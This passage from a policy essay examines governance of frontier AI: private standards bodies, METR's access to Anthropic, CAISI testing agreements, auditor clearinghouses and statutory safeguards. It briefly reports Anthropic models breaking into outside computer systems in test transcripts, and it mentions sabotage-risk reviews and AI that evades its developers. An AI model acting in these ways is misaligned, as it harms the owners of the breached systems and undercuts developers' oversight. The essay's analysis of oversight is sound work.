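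Google and Thomas could answer that they do not want self-regulation to replace all other regulation. Google would leave everyday uses of AI to existing laws and some new ones, and Thomas would confine the private body to catastrophic risks. But somebody has to decide which dangers are frontier and which are everyday, and Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define "what counts as an AI problem".

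Steele's objection may apply most strongly to SAFA, although SAFA has the least legal authority of the five bodies. Officials asked the companies to agree on standards before the government did more, so a voluntary body could become a reason to put off legislation. Someone involved in the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, similarly told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organization.

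Gadinis thinks a private standards body could still earn trust if its founders gave up control of it. International accounting standards began in 1973 as a project of the accounting profession. The SEC refused to recognize them until the organization changed. In 2001 the board's members became full-time, left their firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. SAFA could adopt a similar structure without waiting for Congress, provided Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to let outsiders write their rules.

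### Objections that depend on the power to bind or exclude

The constitutional objection does not apply to SAFA as the companies described it, because nobody would have to follow its standards. It would apply to Google's FARO if Congress made its rules binding, and to Hassabis's body once passing its evaluations became compulsory. Neither proposal gives enough detail about the supervising agency to show that the arrangement would meet the courts' tests. Bessent's plan might copy the SEC's powers over FINRA, but the public reports do not confirm this.

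Thomas deals with most of the rule-making problem by requiring an agency to approve every rule. The board's independence is harder to secure. Thomas relies on the board to protect AI policy from sudden political changes because, as Gadinis puts it, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, following the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. But a president could still influence Thomas's body through the agency that approves its rules, which also approves its budget and can veto its new governors.

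The protection also depends on the courts treating the body as private. Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent governors in the statute, or set up a committee with political representatives to choose them. Either method would make the body look more like part of the government. If a court held that it was part of the government, Congress could not appoint the governors itself, and the court would probably strike down the rule that only the board can remove them. Developers and civil-society groups could avoid some of this risk by founding the body and choosing its first board before Congress gave it any powers.

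Even a lawful design would lose some of the speed that was a main reason for using a private body. The Cato Institute essay points out that courts demand more supervision as a private body gains power over unwilling companies, and that each approval, hearing and appeal takes time. The essay predicts that a broad AI regulator would follow the path of securities self-regulation, with the government gradually taking control.

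In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier asked Google's Kent Walker whether a FARO might slowly turn into the sluggish agency it was meant to replace. Walker answered that its designers should learn from earlier private regulators and that standards must evolve "at the speed of the technology". His answer describes the goal well but does not explain how an agency could approve new standards so quickly.

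Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months. If an agency published a new test for comment on January 1 and had the same time limits as the SEC, it would normally have until mid-February to act, but a disputed test could take until late August. By then the body would have prepared two more versions, while developers would still be taking the test that the January version was meant to replace.

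Thomas's two articles show the same conflict. In April he wanted new benchmarks and other minor changes to take effect at once, with the agency free to suspend them later. By July he had concluded that no rule could take effect without government approval. The July version is safer in court, but it gives up the immediate updates that would have helped most with fast-changing tests, unless benchmark updates somehow do not count as rules.

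The law itself may cause less delay than this suggests. After the phone-bill decision, an official could probably approve a new test on the day it arrived. Understanding the test takes longer, and an agency that approves a test without understanding it repeats the FAA's mistake with the 737 MAX. The conflict is therefore mainly between speed and informed judgment, and Congress can ease it by paying for officials who follow the body's work closely enough to decide within a week.

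The Cato essay also proposes stricter procedures for decisions with more serious consequences. Private experts could update technical methods continuously and carry out routine audits under agreed protocols. A model with a minor fault could get a provisional certificate and a deadline for fixing it. Hearings, agency decisions and court review would apply to proposals to block a model or impose another costly penalty. Several specialized bodies would divide the private work among them.

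This would keep most of the work fast, but not always the most urgent work, which may involve a finding that calls for blocking a release. It also requires recognizing which technical changes are decisions about the market. Lowering a danger threshold from 60 correct answers to 40 looks routine, but it can ban a model if the law forbids releasing any model that reaches the threshold. SAFA could make the same change overnight without asking any official, and a developer that disliked the new threshold could ignore it.

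## Ways to keep private evaluators advisory

No law would refer to SAFA's tests, so they would stay advisory but be easy to ignore. Several other arrangements would give an evaluator's findings more weight without giving them legal effect. Any of these arrangements could become coercive if a law, an agency or a major customer later penalized a bad result.

### A contract with a right to publish

The simplest arrangement is a contract between a developer and an evaluator, with no statute needed. The contract lets the evaluator examine the developer's models and records and publish its conclusions even if the developer dislikes them, but nobody has to act on those conclusions.

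An evaluator's right to publish means little if the developer can block the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR about part of Anthropic's August report, under terms that let the company veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic gave up the veto in the terms it announced on October 15. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

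Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's findings can be made public, an advantage over bank examiners, whose findings normally stay confidential.

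The main drawback of a contract is that the evaluator depends on the developer. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A contract could also become coercive if every large insurer and cloud provider insisted on a favorable METR report, because a developer could then hardly refuse METR's terms. Insurers and cloud providers could reduce that risk by accepting a report from any evaluator that meets published criteria.

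### What METR saw and what Anthropic changed

METR's October review rested entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and METR could check very little for itself. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it let METR publish this serious criticism and redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

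In the next, deeper assessment, from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw internal training measures and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities.

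METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The benchmark estimate was 1.9, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If a law had imposed a penalty at a threshold of 2, METR's choice of method would therefore have largely determined whether Anthropic was penalized.

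Outsiders could not check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, so the narrower redaction categories it announced in October remain untested.

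METR's access still let it see a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public report in August said that AI had made the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

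Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The company had METR's findings by then, but the timing does not prove they caused the decision.

Earlier reviews had clearer effects. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and received a revised version on March 3. It expected the public report to follow that version. METR also expected Anthropic to revise its report on automated research, in which the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

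Preparing for an outside review can matter as much as the reviewer's advice. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts they had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

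These reviews improved Anthropic's reports and its knowledge of its own incidents. There is less evidence that they changed how it trains or releases models. A company that wanted to hide something could have refused the review. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' disclosures were good but depended only on "their goodwill".

### CAISI's voluntary agreements

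The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, also depends on companies' consent. Its first agreements date from August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The office agreed to suggest safety improvements but gained no power to stop a release.

The agreements have produced some quick repairs. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It had good reason to, because the flaws threatened its own customers and took little work to fix. Advice to delay a profitable model would be a harder test of the arrangement.

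The current terms are hard to assess. The White House finalized a wider voluntary testing framework on August 3, 2026, but disclosed neither the document nor the measures that testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than a month later, it still had not released the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether an official's request to a developer falls within the program.

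CAISI's place in government makes this more serious. It belongs to the department that used export controls to take Fable 5 offline, so a developer may reasonably treat a suggestion from CAISI's testers as a warning. By November the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A test result could then influence decisions about a company without any published procedure.

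Publishing the framework would be the simplest remedy. The text should say who receives test results, what officials may use them for, and whether a company can leave without losing other business with the government. Details of dangerous tests could stay secret.

### Reports that an agency must judge for itself

Congress could instead require an evaluator to report to an agency, which would have to make its own finding before restricting anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, private verifiers can recommend fixes, but only the Secretary of Commerce can issue orders.

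Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives useful help with a pathogen in 12 of 100 attempts. Under a strict version of this rule, the agency's staff would have to examine the answers, decide whether the help was dangerous and explain why the existing safeguards were inadequate, rather than simply write that the agency accepts the report. The developer could challenge that explanation in court. The drawback is that this takes time and expertise, which is a bigger problem if the model is already on sale.

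A later law can undo the separation without changing the evaluator's work. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of outside medical experts, has graded screening tests and other preventive care since 1984. Its grades were only advice until 2010, when Congress required most private health insurers to cover any service graded A or B at no charge to the patient.

Employers who objected to this requirement argued that the panel's members now held government power without a proper appointment. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the health secretary can remove the members at will and review their recommendations before they take effect. The legal basis for the panel's power over insurers was thus a politician's control over the panel. An AI evaluator that values its independence therefore has good reason to resist having its recommendations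 made binding.

### Specialized bodies under existing agencies

The Cato Institute essay proposes dividing evaluation among private bodies that each specialize in one danger. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would tell all the agencies about advances in AI, define which models count as frontier models, and set a minimum standard for evaluations.

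An agency would make coercive decisions itself or review them before they took effect. The essay argues that agencies with experience in a field could supervise private evaluators better than a new agency could supervise a single large evaluator. Evaluators could also check each other's work, which might expose one that was too lenient.

This argument is fairly strong for biology, where the health department already employs people who understand pathogens. They would still need to learn how to test a model, since a poorly worded prompt can make a dangerous system look harmless. The proposal works less well for loss of control, which the essay names among the main risks of frontier AI, because no existing agency has long experience with AI systems that evade their developers.

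Some dangers would also involve more than one body's field. A model might help someone break into a laboratory's network and then alter its orders for genetic material. The cyber body could pass the first step as a common hacking technique, and the biology body might never test it. Somebody, probably CAISI, would have to test the whole sequence.

According to the essay, developers might try to get their models into the jurisdiction of the most lenient body. The minimum standard is meant to prevent this, but it could bring back coercion. If an agency barred any model that had not met the standard, and only one private body could certify models, that body would control which models could be released in its field. To avoid this, the agency would need to accept results from other evaluators or be able to run the test itself.

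### A clearinghouse that chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that selects its own evaluator can pick a friendly one, even if an agency later reads the report. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would remove that choice. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, assign them to audits and fund the system with fees from companies that opt in. The government would directly oversee the auditors.

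An auditor's next assignment would then come from the clearinghouse, so it would have less reason to please the developer. New firms could also enter the market without first winning a contract from one of a few large companies. But a voluntary fee may not fund the system for long, and the developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to join. The clearinghouse would also need to pay people who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

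The proposal responds partly to Supreme Court decisions that have weakened federal agencies' independence and reduced the weight given to their expertise. A federal clearinghouse would face the same problem, because an administration could send a strict auditor to a company it disliked and a lenient one to a company it favored. Choosing auditors at random from a published list would make such favoritism harder.

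Accreditation, like California's registry of auditors, could become a license if, for example, government buyers accepted reports only from accredited firms. A later law would also coerce developers if it required them to get a favorable report from the clearinghouse before releasing a model.

### The experiment in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence about choosing and paying auditors centrally. Large polluting plants there had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The auditors could not punish anyone, but the regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off.

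*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new system and left the others under the old rules. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid each auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated about a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

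Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so a difference in the auditors' honesty or skill cannot explain the result.

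Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator. In 2015 Gujarat required random assignment across the state.

The experiment is strong evidence that how an auditor gets work can affect what it reports. It cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone, because the researchers also changed how auditors were paid and checked. A clearinghouse that adopted only random assignment might get a much smaller improvement.

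AI test results may be easier to check than factory emissions, because an agency can run the same prompts on the same saved version of a model, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. If a clearinghouse randomly repeated a fifth of all tests, an evaluator that falsified ten results would have only about an 11% chance that none of them would be rechecked (0.8^10). Repeating a test would catch false reporting, but not a bad choice of prompts or an overly lenient threshold.

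Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because AI has only a few small evaluators with different specialties, while Gujarat had many auditors who could do much the same job. An expert in AI deception assigned to a pathogen test would be wasting time and might miss the danger. A clearinghouse could choose at random among the evaluators qualified for a particular risk, but for some risks there might be only two. It would also want to keep each evaluator with the same developer for a year or two, because learning how a developer works takes months.

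METR and AVERI already refuse cash from frontier developers, so central payment would change less for them than for a consulting firm. They would still benefit if a developer could not replace them after a critical report. For that, a binding contract or a law would have to require the developer to grant access to whichever evaluator the clearinghouse sends.

The regulator's role limits the comparison most. Gujarat's auditors were advisory, but they reported to an agency that could shut down a plant. The experiment therefore supports independent advice backed by public enforcement, but it does not show that a developer would act on an honest report if no official could enforce a response.

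### Writing the limits into law

Whichever arrangement Congress chose, the wording of the statute would determine whether the evaluator stayed advisory. Six provisions would do most of the work:

| Provision | What the statute could say | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic effect | A finding changes nobody's rights or duties until the agency issues its own order | Another law or agency attaches a consequence to the finding |
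| More than one evaluator | The agency must consider a report from any evaluator that meets published criteria | Only one organization can afford to qualify |
| Written public reasons | The agency must publish its response to each serious finding within 30 days, leaving out dangerous details | Staff copy the evaluator's reasoning |
| De novo review | The agency decides afresh and can rerun the tests | Nobody at the agency knows how to run them |
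| Expiry dates | A finding lapses after six months or when the model changes substantially | Officials renew old findings without checking them |
| Separate staff | People who test models may not prosecute or judge developers | Urgent evidence does not reach the officials who can act |

The ban on automatic effect should also cover favorable findings, including any passing result that would shield a developer from lawsuits. Congress has gone further with the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate transport companies. Its accident reports, which state the probable cause, are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. Companies can therefore cooperate with less fear that the report will be used against them in court, but injured people lose useful evidence. For AI, courts could admit an evaluator's report and let both sides dispute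 it.

Having several evaluators helps only if the developer cannot keep buying opinions until it gets a favorable one. Competition among credit rating agencies, for example, let banks look for higher ratings. A statute could require the developer to disclose every evaluation it commissioned for a model, including those it stopped early.

A finding about one version of a model may be wrong about the next, so it should not stay on the developer's record for years. But if a certificate is required, its expiry could shut a company out of the market. It would be safer for an adverse finding to lapse unless the agency acts on it, and for the lapse of a favorable finding to leave the model's legal status unchanged. Congress could also have an evaluator's official role end after five years unless Congress votes to continue that role.

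Separating testers from enforcers would make it easier for a developer's employees to speak openly. In American aviation, pilots have been able since 1976 to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA generally cannot use those reports to punish the pilots unless they involve accidents or crimes. An AI evaluator could promise employees similar protection for honest mistakes.

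Any barrier that keeps an evaluator's findings from the agency must have an exception for urgent danger, because some concerns about the 737 MAX never reached the FAA. The evaluator should have to report the danger, and the agency's own staff would then gather the evidence for any penalty.

### Advice that officials ignore or accept too easily

Advisory bodies can achieve a good deal, even though they can be ignored. Companies and agencies have adopted more than 80% of the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations, by the board's own count. But the board has much more leverage than a private AI evaluator with only a contract. It can compel evidence, it publishes its findings, and the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days.

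Even the board has sometimes waited decades for action on its recommendations. It first called for automatic train controls after a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, but Congress required them on many railroads only in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. The railroads had resisted mainly because of the cost, and AI developers may resist expensive fixes too. Publicity works best when customers care about the danger and the fix is cheap, and works poorly when the developer benefits from delay while everyone else bears the risks.

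For that reason, a private contract alone is too weak for the most serious dangers. An agency should receive findings about those dangers and have the power to act on them. Requiring the agency to publish a reply would also make it accountable if it did not act.

The opposite danger is that the agency accepts whatever the evaluator recommends. *Consumers' Research* may well allow this as long as the agency could have refused.

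An agency that usually agrees with its outside advisers may still be judging the evidence for itself. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found in 2019 that the Food and Drug Administration disagreed with about 22% of its outside committees' votes between 2008 and 2015. In most of those disagreements, the agency was more cautious than its advisers. It could depart from their advice because it had its own scientific reviewers, who could assess the same evidence.

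An AI agency could build that ability at a modest cost. Judging by its staffing, METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Spending that much time twice a year at each of six developers would take about 330 person-weeks, or about seven full-time reviewers, for one type of risk. Four types would take nearly 30 reviewers. They would be expensive and hard to recruit, but the agency would need far fewer if they rechecked only a random sample of results and every finding serious enough to justify an order.
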